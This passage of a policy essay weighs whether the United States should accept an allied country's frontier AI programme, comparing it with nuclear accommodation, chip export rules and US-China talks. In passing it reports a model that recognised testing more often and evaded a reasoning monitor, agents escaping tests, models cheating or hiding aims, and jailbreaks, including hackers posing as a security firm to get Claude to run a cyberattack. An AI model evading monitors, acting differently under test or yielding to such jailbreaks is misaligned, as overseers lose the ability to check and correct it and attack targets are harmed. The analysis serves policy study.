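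Naam uses a stricter standard, the length of task at which AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time. He puts it at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, so benchmarks seem to overstate how much real research AI can do alone. Even so, success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. On this evidence, AI is clearly speeding up research at the leading companies, but a lasting doubling is one plausible reading of one year of data from one company.

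### What could serve as a line

If a programme keeps changing, the government that accepted it needs to know when to reconsider. Israel promised not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In 1968 its ambassador in Washington, Yitzhak Rabin, told American officials that a country had not introduced a weapon until it had tested and announced it. The United States at first wanted the promise to rule out possession but came to tolerate the Israeli reading. Both governments then knew which acts would end the arrangement, and other countries could have seen those acts too. Congress similarly made nuclear trade with India conditional on no further tests.

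Nuclear tests are easy to detect, though governments sometimes disagree about what was detected. According to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters after the first Soviet test in 1949. Some senior American officials still refused to believe that the Soviet Union had the bomb. In September 1979, an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern ocean that looked like a nuclear explosion. Many people suspected an Israeli test, but a White House panel concluded that the flash probably wasn't a nuclear explosion.

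The essay expects no equivalent of the paper filter for superintelligence. Governments might not know when a rival had reached it, and might take a long time to recognise that anyone had. A few other events could still tell Washington when to look again at a friend's programme:

- **Releasing a model.** Everyone can see a release, but the models behind Anthropic's reported acceleration were unreleased. Israel's silence was useful because much of the danger lay in how Arab governments and Moscow would react to an open bomb. A developer's silence about a model doesn't stop the model from causing an accident or speeding up research.
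- **Using more than an agreed amount of computing power.** Large data centres are hard to hide. But faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, if METR is right, so a limit of this kind could have missed it.
- **Reaching an agreed score.** OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models in early training has fallen, and proposes that companies use this as a measure for pacing development, according to thezvi, in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It leaves out whatever the model learns in later training, and outsiders would have to trust or check the figures.
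- **Crossing a danger threshold that the developer has defined.** GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI wrote the threshold and decided for itself that the model had reached it.

Even people with inside access can disagree about whether a model has crossed such a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A patron would probably do better to agree on regular inspections in advance than to wait for an event as clear as a nuclear test.

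### How quickly a safety judgement goes out of date

Suppose American experts inspect an ally's developer thoroughly and correctly conclude that its model is unlikely to cause a serious accident. The developer then trains a more capable one. The ally is as friendly as before, but the experts can't learn anything about the new model from that friendliness.

METR's review shows how quickly such a judgement can become outdated. METR published the review on 5 November, less than four months after the date of the models it covered. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models, one in August or September and the other in September or October.

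The methods of inspection can also stop working. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's test results, in which GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had. In some tests it was also better at evading a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. A reassuring result from repeating last year's inspection on this year's model might therefore mean less than it did before.

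Experts who follow the field closely have underestimated how fast AI would progress. Besides Cotra's forecast of task horizons, thezvi mentions that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. An official who approved a programme in January based on such forecasts would have had good reason to reconsider it by November.

Nuclear safety judgements went out of date too. Eisenhower's assurances to Macmillan about American weapons no longer held once sealed-pit designs entered service. But a new type of warhead took years to develop and deploy, and the owner knew when it was changing designs. With AI, a change in the training method can give a model new abilities or ways of cheating that nobody chose.

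Later models might also be safer. At OpenAI, the documented time that researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026. If this work succeeds, a friendly owner's next model could be less likely to cause an accident than the one American officials approved, but they would still have to examine it to find out. This supports the argument about owner friendliness, because officials have to keep reassessing the accident risk even when the owner is a friend.

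### When the friend might pull ahead

Growing capability also has an effect that counts against the argument. An AI system might eventually become powerful enough to give its owner a decisive advantage, a lead so large that other countries could no longer resist what the owner wanted. The Modern War Institute essay describes how superintelligence might do this by defeating every cyber defence, disabling an enemy's command systems or greatly speeding up economic growth. It might even find the submarines that a secure second strike depends on, though AI could also help hide them.

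The essay also gives reasons for doubt. Countries have usually taken years or decades to absorb technologies as broad as electricity, and an advantage in finding weapons could be brief if the other side adapts. But if a decisive advantage is possible at all, the intentions of whoever gets it matter enormously.

If Britain's goodwill had vanished, the threat of American retaliation would still have deterred a British nuclear attack on the United States. A country that had fallen hopelessly behind an ally in AI might have no similar protection if that ally's goodwill vanished.

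In the opening illustration, friendliness removed 36 per cent of the danger from the less dangerous AI programme. Suppose that years of progress double the danger from sources other than the owner's intentions, from 30 units to 60, while the prospect of a decisive advantage multiplies the danger from those intentions by six, from 20 to 120. A friendly owner who still removes nine-tenths of the danger from intentions now removes 108 of 180 units, or 60 per cent. Friendliness has become much more valuable, but the remaining danger has also grown, from 32 units to 72.

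It is harder to believe here that friendliness removes nine-tenths of the danger from intentions, because the friendship has to last as long as the advantage does. A friendly prime minister may lose the next election, and even close friendships between states can end badly, as the one between Moscow and Beijing in the 1950s did. If doubts about the future meant that friendliness removed only half of the danger from intentions, it would remove 60 of the 180 units, or a third.

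American officials may not need to worry about this for some time. A friendly entrant that stays behind American companies cannot gain a decisive advantage over the United States, although it might gain one over its neighbours. Faster research would probably make it harder for a follower to overtake. If the frontier advanced 28 points a year instead of 14, a follower one year behind would trail by 28 points. The leader might also keep its best research models for itself. The risk is greater if the ally starts close to the frontier or finds a much better method.

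### If progress levels off

All of this assumes that AI keeps improving. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, forecast that progress on METR's tasks would slow that year or the next. According to the post, companies could very quickly increase the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, the practice-and-reward training behind much of the recent improvement, while it was only a small part of their total. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total.

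METR's November results do not show this slowdown in software tasks. METR also saw no important bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it was not confident because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

Washington could accept a friend's programme once and for all only if progress nearly stopped. Even if frontier progress slowed to 6 points a year, the rate for models without reasoning training, a follower that stayed one year behind would match today's best model in a year and be 6 points above it in two. If progress nearly stopped, accepting the programme would be more like accepting a finished arsenal. Washington would know roughly how capable the friend's model could become, though much of the danger might remain.

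### Whether Washington could take its acceptance back

A friendly developer needs a steady supply of new chips to keep up with the frontier. American companies design most of the best ones, and the US government can restrict their export. Washington could therefore accept a programme now and refuse it further chips later if the programme became too dangerous. Britain's nuclear force depends on the United States in a similar way, because it draws its Trident missiles from a pool shared with the US Navy.

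Washington's ability to refuse new chips gives it real control and makes accepting a friend's programme less risky. But the ally would still have the chips it already owns, and if training methods keep improving at the rate cited earlier, those chips could do eight times as much after two years. A developer at the frontier would fall behind without new chips, but its models could still become more dangerous than they were when Washington cut off the supply.

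The United States also depends on its partners in turn. Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory they need, and a Dutch company is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Washington would find it much harder to cut off one of these partners than to cut off a country that contributes nothing to the supply of chips. It would also have to decide when the ally's programme had become too dangerous, without the flash or radioactive dust that can reveal a nuclear test.

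## Reasons the owner still matters

Governments want AI for some purposes that harm people, and a model that works perfectly will serve those purposes better than a faulty one. People who think the owner still matters can point to these deliberate uses, even though accidents, theft and rapid progress can make a friendly country's AI dangerous when nobody in its government means any harm. They can also point to the value of keeping the strongest AI in democratic hands and to the help with safety that friendly countries can give each other.

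### Systems that do what they are told

A state with a reliable and very capable model could use it to break into foreign networks, threaten a neighbour, watch its own citizens or plan an invasion. Better alignment would not help the victims, because the model would already be doing what its owner wanted. This reason holds only if AI will give governments much more power to do such things, and some governments will want to do them while others won't.

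There is already some evidence for both. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude by telling it they were a security firm testing defences. Claude then carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation by itself. The roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

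In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had closed accounts apparently linked to the Chinese government. One user had asked for help with a proposal for tracking the travel of Uyghurs, a Muslim minority that the government has repressed. The public depends on OpenAI, an American company, for the account of who was behind the misuse.

Anthropic, the American company that owns Claude, meant the targets no harm, but that did not prevent the Chinese hackers from using the model to attack them. However, Anthropic was running Claude on its own servers, so it could notice the hackers and shut them out. Nobody would have shut them out if they had used an equally capable model belonging to their own government, which gives a hostile state a good reason to want its own model.

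The argument about owner friendliness is consistent with all this, since a smaller share of the danger can still be large. However, a friend's promise may also be less reliable for AI than for nuclear weapons. The nuclear promise covers one act that an ally would almost never want to commit. AI has many lesser hostile uses, including espionage, which friendly countries already practice against each other. The United States remained friends with Israel after the 1985 arrest of Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst who was spying for Israel. It also remained friends with Germany after the German government complained in 2013 that American intelligence might have monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone.

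An ally could therefore use a good hacking model to steal American companies' secrets and still be an ally. Friendliness might remove less than the nine-tenths of deliberate danger assumed in the earlier illustrations, although the remaining danger would mostly be spying, which is much less serious than conquest. Owner friendliness, as defined here, also doesn't measure how safe a government's own citizens are, because a government can be friendly to Washington and repressive at home.

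### The case for a democratic lead

If AI could give its owner a decisive advantage, it would matter a great deal whether a democracy or a dictatorship got it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay that reportedly influenced American policymakers. He thought superintelligence would give a military advantage comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. He wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum) in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best people at every kind of mental work. He also thought a long lead would make AI safer, because a country that was two years ahead, rather than two months, would have time to slow down and solve safety problems.

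Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a coalition of democracies in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Its members would secure their supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from their adversaries. They would "use AI to achieve robust military superiority" and share the benefits with countries that supported them. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for spreading civilian nuclear technology. He hoped the result could be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the dominance Western democracies had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

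Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind views like these: somebody can build AGI soon, whoever controls it will be able to dominate everyone else, a country's security depends on who controls it, and at least one rival is racing or likely to race.

Amodei's emphasis had changed by 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that January, he still put the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power, and he still opposed selling it chips. But his list also included democracies and AI companies, and he wanted limits on how democracies could use AI on their own people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, he wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. He called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.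 A slower pace is hard to reconcile with his earlier advice to build quickly, unless the democracies are far enough ahead to slow down and keep their lead.

The case for a democratic lead is a good reason to care who owns frontier AI, but it doesn't clearly favour each friendly country having its own programme. An allied developer that competed with American companies for chips might shrink the American lead over China. The coalition Amodei proposes would fit better with a joint programme, or with allies supplying chips and researchers to the leading developer among them.

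### Whether the race defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument the assumptions that make people want to race. They assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first. The advantage would have to come suddenly, since rivals could otherwise keep up or interfere, and it would have to overcome their nuclear deterrent.

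A well-informed Chinese or Russian government would then regard an American project as a threat to its survival. It might attack the data centres before the project was finished, perhaps by hacking or with conventional weapons, and hope the war stayed limited. It might instead try to steal the model. If it succeeded, the United States would lose some or all of its lead.

Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this. The rivals might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no reason to race them. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely because it needs enormous data centres. Or the rivals might expect to win the race themselves, but then the race would be so close that the safety margin Aschenbrenner wanted would disappear.

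If the United States finished the project anyway, it would have to control a system more powerful than any army. The sudden progress that produced its advantage would also leave very little time to develop new ways to control the system. Even if control worked, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup much easier.

That last danger is a particular problem when relying on a friendly owner, because American officials can judge only the government that exists before the system is built. A superintelligence might put an ally under the control of a few people whose intentions nobody in Washington had considered when it accepted the programme, whereas the bomb did not change how Britain governed itself.

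Supporters of racing often reply that all this is regrettable but unavoidable. They see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. They don't claim that fear of an accident is always enough to stop a state. In one of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It builds it anyway, because it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, and considers that just as bad as losing control.

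Suppose a state believes that its rival will hold back with probability p. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is therefore worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if p is greater than one-ninth, or about 11 per cent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and change the payoffs as their argument proceeds. The last column below shows the result of the same calculation for each stage.

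| Payoffs | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Holding back is better if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Never better |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Never better |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Never better |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
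| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 11% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so the percentages are not estimates. In the first three rows, racing is never worse than holding back, whatever the rival does. Holding back becomes the better choice only when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, mainly because states that both held back could cooperate on safety. Someone who expects little from that cooperation could accept everything they write about the dangers of a race and still want to race.

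Other arguments against racing don't depend on these numbers. A race that doubled the speed of development would give safety researchers advanced models to study sooner, which supporters of racing often cite as a benefit, but researchers would have only half as long with each generation before the next arrived. Tests that reveal a dangerous model also achieve little if fear of losing keeps the developer from stopping. And a race would leave too little time to pass laws or negotiate with China.

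Katzke and Futerman's argument holds only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, since rivals would have much less reason to attack a project that promised only gradual gains. Political leaders must also understand the risks and care most about survival. Finally, each side must be able to monitor the other, at least imperfectly. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary AI development and would need data centres that are easy to see.

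The claim that outsiders could detect a separate AI project was more plausible in 2024 than it is now. Companies use the models they sell to speed up their own research, so a separate project may never exist. If METR is right about the causes of Anthropic's recent acceleration, a satellite photograph would not have revealed it. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better training methods could make verification harder.

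Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely less on a decisive advantage, and they doubt that a small lead would provide one. The winner might need to be many steps ahead, and a rival that can steal models may never fall that far behind. Their argument depends on the assumption that China is not certain to race, and is less likely to if the United States holds back. They take no position on what the United States should do if China were going to race regardless. They argue that no real race was under way in 2025, citing low government investment, researchers who still moved between countries, and the many frontier models with open weights. Open weights have become weaker evidence since Chinese companies began to restrict their best models.

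The owner still matters under both replies. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by the United States would be preferable to one dominated by China or Russia, provided the United States remained a liberal democracy, but they deny that this preference justifies hurrying. Likewise, American officials can prefer that an ally such as France, rather than China, gets a powerful system without concluding that they should help France get it sooner.

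### Help between nuclear powers

Friendship can also reduce the danger of accidents if it gives experts from one country access to another's programme, as when the United States helped France in the 1970s. The French had broken off talks with Washington about nuclear weapons safety in the 1960s, but asked to resume them in 1970. According to the Wilson Center, American officials were receptive partly because they hoped to learn more about the French arsenal.

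Nixon approved the safety talks with the French in March 1971. His administration then won over the congressional committee responsible for atomic energy, and the talks began in June 1972. The Americans could explain the principles but not the details of permissive action links, which lock a weapon to prevent accidental or unauthorised use. State Department officials came away thinking the French were cautious about safety.

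The United States learned even more by helping France with its missiles. In June 1971 the two countries agreed that the French would send summaries of their technical problems and the Americans would reply with advice. During these meetings, the French took the American team to Bordeaux and showed them the missiles and the production sites. The Soviet Union would probably not have given the Americans the same access.

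The arrangement also survived a serious quarrel. After the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, Kissinger told the French ambassador that the Europeans had behaved like hostile powers. France's newest requests for nuclear help made no progress, but the safety talks and previously agreed missile help continued. In 1985 the two governments expanded their agreement to cover classified information on the safety, security and reliability of nuclear activities, according to an American statement in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*.

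Access did not necessarily give Washington influence over French policy. Kissinger wanted to hand out the help slowly and use it to weaken European unity, which had nothing to do with preventing accidents. When the arrangement became public in 1989, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) reported that France confirmed receiving technical help but insisted that the help had no effect on its independent decisions. The French government would probably have claimed that in any case, but nothing suggests that the help gave Washington any say in whether France would use its weapons.

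The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied American attempts to cooperate on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, later Russia, and with China. According to Hatz, Ding's 2024 study found that the complexity of the safety technology and the trust between the two sides matter most. Trust matters more as the technology becomes more complex, because sharing a complex technology takes close technical cooperation, during which each side may reveal secrets about its own weapons.

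If Ding's finding also applies to AI, it is a strong argument for friendship. One developer can tell another that its agents escaped from a test and still reveal little about how it trained them. Finding out why a model cheats, or whether it has hidden aims, may require access to its weights, its training records and the people who built it. The United States might manage to exchange incident reports with China, but it would probably need a friendly partner for investigations that require that much access.

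RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly warns that technical help could also make Chinese AI more capable, and suggests that Washington might do better to discuss incident reporting and risk management procedures. But it also cites American cooperation with the Soviet Union on permissive action links as evidence that earlier contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. Some of the necessary trust is between specialists. Governments can build it even with an enemy, and may lack it with an ally if their experts have never met.

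### Friends who escape scrutiny

A patron may also examine a programme less carefully because it belongs to a friend. In the 1960s Israel let American scientists inspect its nuclear reactor at Dimona but concealed the underground plant for extracting plutonium. Washington stopped sending inspectors after Nixon and Meir reached their understanding in 1969.

The French arrangement escaped some scrutiny within the American government. Kissinger liked negative guidance because he thought it would not need Congress's consent, and in the summer of 1973 he met the French defence minister in secret, without telling the State Department. He had decided that a better French force was useful to the United States, so he had little reason to invite objections.

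The same could happen with AI. If an ally's model became important to American defence, or an ally's factories supplied American chips, officials might avoid questions that could embarrass the ally. They might also assume that developers in friendly countries are careful, although some are much more careful than others. Friendly countries may therefore be among the last places Washington thinks of sending inspectors, even though they may be the most willing to admit them.

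### A promise about use and a route to inspection

People who call another country friendly may mean that it won't use its AI against them. They may also mean that it will let them examine its AI and will listen to their concerns. Owner friendliness, as defined here, covers only the first meaning. Countries that are friendly in this sense often allow inspection and influence too, but Israel was friendly in this sense and still blocked both for its nuclear program.

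Both can be added to the opening illustration. There, the less dangerous AI programme carried 20 units of danger from its owner's intentions and 30 from other sources, while the nuclear programme carried 90 and 10. As before, friendliness removes nine-tenths of the danger from intentions. Suppose that inspection and technical help remove half of the rest, whoever the owner is.

| Owner | AI danger left | Nuclear danger left |
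|---|---|---|
| Friend, not inspected | 32 | 19 |
| Friend, inspected | 17 | 14 |
| Rival, not inspected | 50 | 100 |
| Rival, inspected | 35 | 95 |

With these invented figures, an uninspected friend with nuclear weapons is far safer than a rival that accepts inspectors. For AI, the two are almost equally dangerous, at 32 and 35 units. Inspecting the friend reduces the danger from its AI programme by 15 units, but from its nuclear programme by only 5.

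The argument therefore makes a friendly owner's promise about how it will use its AI a weaker reason to accept its programme. The promise is still worth having, but it leaves most of the danger in place. Friendliness still matters as a route to inspection, which becomes more valuable when much of the danger lies in how a developer trains, tests and guards its models.

Unlike the promise, the route has no effect until somebody uses it. Access would also not be enough for American officials to accept the programme. They would first need the ally to agree to delay or withdraw a model if inspectors found a serious problem.

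## How governments have treated friendly countries' AI since 2025

No friendly country has a frontier AI programme for Washington to accept or refuse, and Brookings judges that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone. American officials have instead made smaller decisions about who may use American models and who may have advanced American chips. Those decisions give some idea of what officials consider when a friendly country wants AI.

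### Model access, chips and independent programmes

A country that uses American models over the internet is more like an ally under American nuclear protection than an ally with its own nuclear weapons, because it depends on a system that someone else trained, runs and can switch off.

Advanced chips in a friendly country are more like an exported reactor. They usually serve ordinary customers, and an American company may own and run them, but a local developer could also use them to train a model. A friendly country has an independent frontier programme only when it trains and controls leading models itself. Of these decisions, only accepting such a programme resembles nuclear accommodation.

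Washington has mostly tried to turn allied companies into partners and customers, and there is no public sign that it has asked an ally to stop building models. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes the American AI Export Program, which the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, presented at a summit in India in 2026. The program offers foreign buyers financing and would combine partner countries' leading AI companies with American technology. The criteria for partners are mainly commercial. An ally that joined would get help with its AI industry but would probably find it harder to do without American suppliers.

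### The chip rule and the Gulf agreements

The United States came closest to ranking countries by trust with a chip export rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, the rule barred sales to adversaries such as China and Russia, capped them for about 120 countries and exempted 18 allies, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea.

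The rule capped most countries outside the 18 at roughly 50,000 chips of Nvidia's H100 class through 2027. Leicht's estimate for an allied frontier programme is 3 million chips of a newer and faster type. The cap was under 2 per cent of that number, so it would have made an independent programme very difficult for those countries.

Even this rule used other tests besides friendliness. The capped countries included Israel and Poland, a NATO member. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) notes that the rule also controlled exports of model weights and set security requirements for storing chips. Companies in capped countries could qualify for more chips by meeting security standards. But the controls on weights exempted published models, even though publication is the quickest way for a model to spread.

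BIS gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the changes. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before the deadline. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a replacement.

That same week Trump toured the Gulf, where he and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. Neither country is a treaty ally, and American officials had worried for years about G42's links with China. The approvals tested whether the companies would keep the chips secure and helped American chip sales.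 But 35,000 chips is only about 1 per cent of Leicht's figure, so the approvals did not amount to accepting a frontier programme.

### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

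Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos was available only to selected users. Less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had announced that governments and institutions in 15 partner countries would also get access to Mythos, according to Winter-Levy and his co-authors.

The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. The technique essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. The company had an interest in making the problem sound small. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5,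 clearing the model’s return* adds that the role of an alleged link to China remained unclear even after the suspension ended.

The government restored access in stages. In late June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 back to some users, which DW describes as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks". In export law, diversion means a product reaching someone other than its approved user. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to actively look for and deal with security problems. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick also said that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which sounds more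 like a political requirement than a technical one.

Officials suspended access for security reasons but used nationality to decide who lost it. A jailbreak works for anyone who types it in, yet on paper the order cut off a British civil servant and left an American criminal with access. Leicht thinks the government chose export controls because they were the strongest tool it could use quickly, and that it never seriously considered the effect on allies, whom he calls "collateral damage". If he is right, the episode shows that friendliness did not protect the allies, but not that anyone in Washington had thought about how much it should count.

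The suspension probably also made independent programmes more attractive. An ally with its own frontier model could have kept using it throughout June, whatever the US government thought of Anthropic's safeguards.

*Locked in*, a November report from the British think tank IPPR, says the United States asked AI companies to hold back new models from the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic lists the institute among the organisations that helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. If IPPR is right, the US government was limiting the work of a friendly government that had been helping to make American models safer. That seems unwise unless US officials feared that the institute would leak what it learned, and IPPR does not report such a fear.

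### Security agreements with friends and talks with China

In December 2025 the United States and five partners (Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel) founded Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen technology supply chains. Its stated aim was to reduce "coercive dependencies", or reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries.

Ten members of Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026, according to VOA (2026). They were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. They promised to act together against economic coercion and against the theft or smuggling of AI technologies that could seriously threaten national security. They also promised to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that AI supply chains need.

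The declaration mostly concerns security and supply. Five of the nine partners (India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the UAE) had been subject to the 2025 chip cap. Neither Canada nor any member of the European Union signed. A country's place in the supply chain seems to have mattered at least as much as how long it had been an American ally. VOA's account mentions no limits on the models signatories may build or publish, and no provision for accidents with their own models.

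The US government has instead discussed AI accidents with its main rival, China. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify. By mid-November the channel was still not working, according to VOA. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries also wanted to share ways of testing advanced systems.

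The two leaders met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. In Shenzhen, Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

The talks with China are based on the risk that both countries could suffer from an accident or a misunderstanding. They are not a test of friendliness or of a particular programme's security. This fits the argument about owner friendliness, because the United States has a reason to discuss accidents with any capable developer, even a hostile one. But so far the talks have produced only a channel that does not work yet and an unwritten promise.

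### What allies concluded

Leicht had been sceptical of allied frontier programmes, but the June suspension persuaded him to take them seriously. He still thinks that allies would do best to secure access to American models and make the United States depend on them in return. He argues that if frontier AI gives its owners decisive power and Washington is unreliable, a country needs its own frontier system, and he calls cheaper gestures "sovereignty theatre". He expects some readers to treat his plan as proof that allied frontier programmes are hopeless.

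He thinks that no single country could pay for it. He considers the European Union, Canada and Australia the most likely founders, with an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea, which depend more on American security guarantees. He expects the US government to resist, perhaps by threatening trade or defence cooperation, or by offering one member data centres and an exemption from export controls if it leaves. The members would therefore have to commit most of their money, staff and computing power in advance, in a way that is hard to undo.

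Leicht predicts that the United States would not accommodate a friendly country's serious attempt to develop frontier AI, at least at first. This is believable because Washington pressed several allies to give up the bomb. But American officials might prefer an allied programme they could influence to one they had tried and failed to stop.

Winter-Levy and his co-authors, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in October, think the right strategy depends on how fast frontier AI advances and on the "frontier premium", their term for the gap between the best systems and open or other cheap alternatives. Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small gap gives four scenarios, which they call Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

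Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap. A few companies develop systems that others cannot copy, partly because they have learned to prevent distillation, and American export controls keep China short of chips. Washington then has the means and the motive to restrict the best models. Middle powers would need leverage to make the United States reluctant to cut them off, such as a product essential to the AI supply chain. The Carnegie researchers think such leverage is useful in almost every future.

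An ally has the most reason to build its own frontier model in Chokepoint World, where no model it could download comes close to the frontier. Such a model would probably also be most dangerous there, because it would be improving quickly and attackers could not get anything as good elsewhere. Allies are therefore likely to push hardest for their own programmes when the United States has the most reason to worry about them.

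IPPR reaches a similar view about Britain. It describes one camp that would accept dependence and negotiate the best available terms, and another that would build technology other countries depend on. IPPR doubts that Britain could control an essential part of the supply chain alone and recommends that it pool capabilities with other middle powers.

### Sabotage between rivals and what it means for friends

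*Superintelligence Strategy* does not directly address what to do about a friendly country's AI programme, although its scheme covers most other owners. Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to threaten sabotage to deter each other from seeking AI dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

A state that feared a rival's AI project would begin by spying on it. It might then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail, and later launch open cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply. Physical attacks on data centres would come next, although Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. A state would hold back because it could expect any rival that felt threatened to disable its project. The threat of sabotage would also give states leverage to demand inspections.

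Hendrycks and colleagues recommend nonproliferation for "rogue actors", their term for terrorists and small pariah states. Governments would track advanced chips and prevent these actors from getting dangerous models.

The scheme deals with rival superpowers and rogue actors, so readers have to infer how it applies to a friendly middle power. China would not care that a Canadian or French project was friendly to Washington. It would have the same reason to sabotage that project as an American one if it thought the project might give the American side dominance or the developer might lose control. The United States would then have to decide whether to defend its ally's data centre. Dalton has a similar worry about nuclear-armed allies.

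The United States might also have a reason to disable an ally's AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that loses control of its AI threatens every other state's survival, and an ally could lose control too. But they are writing about rivals, and the United States could ask an ally for an inspection or refuse it chips long before it considered sabotage.

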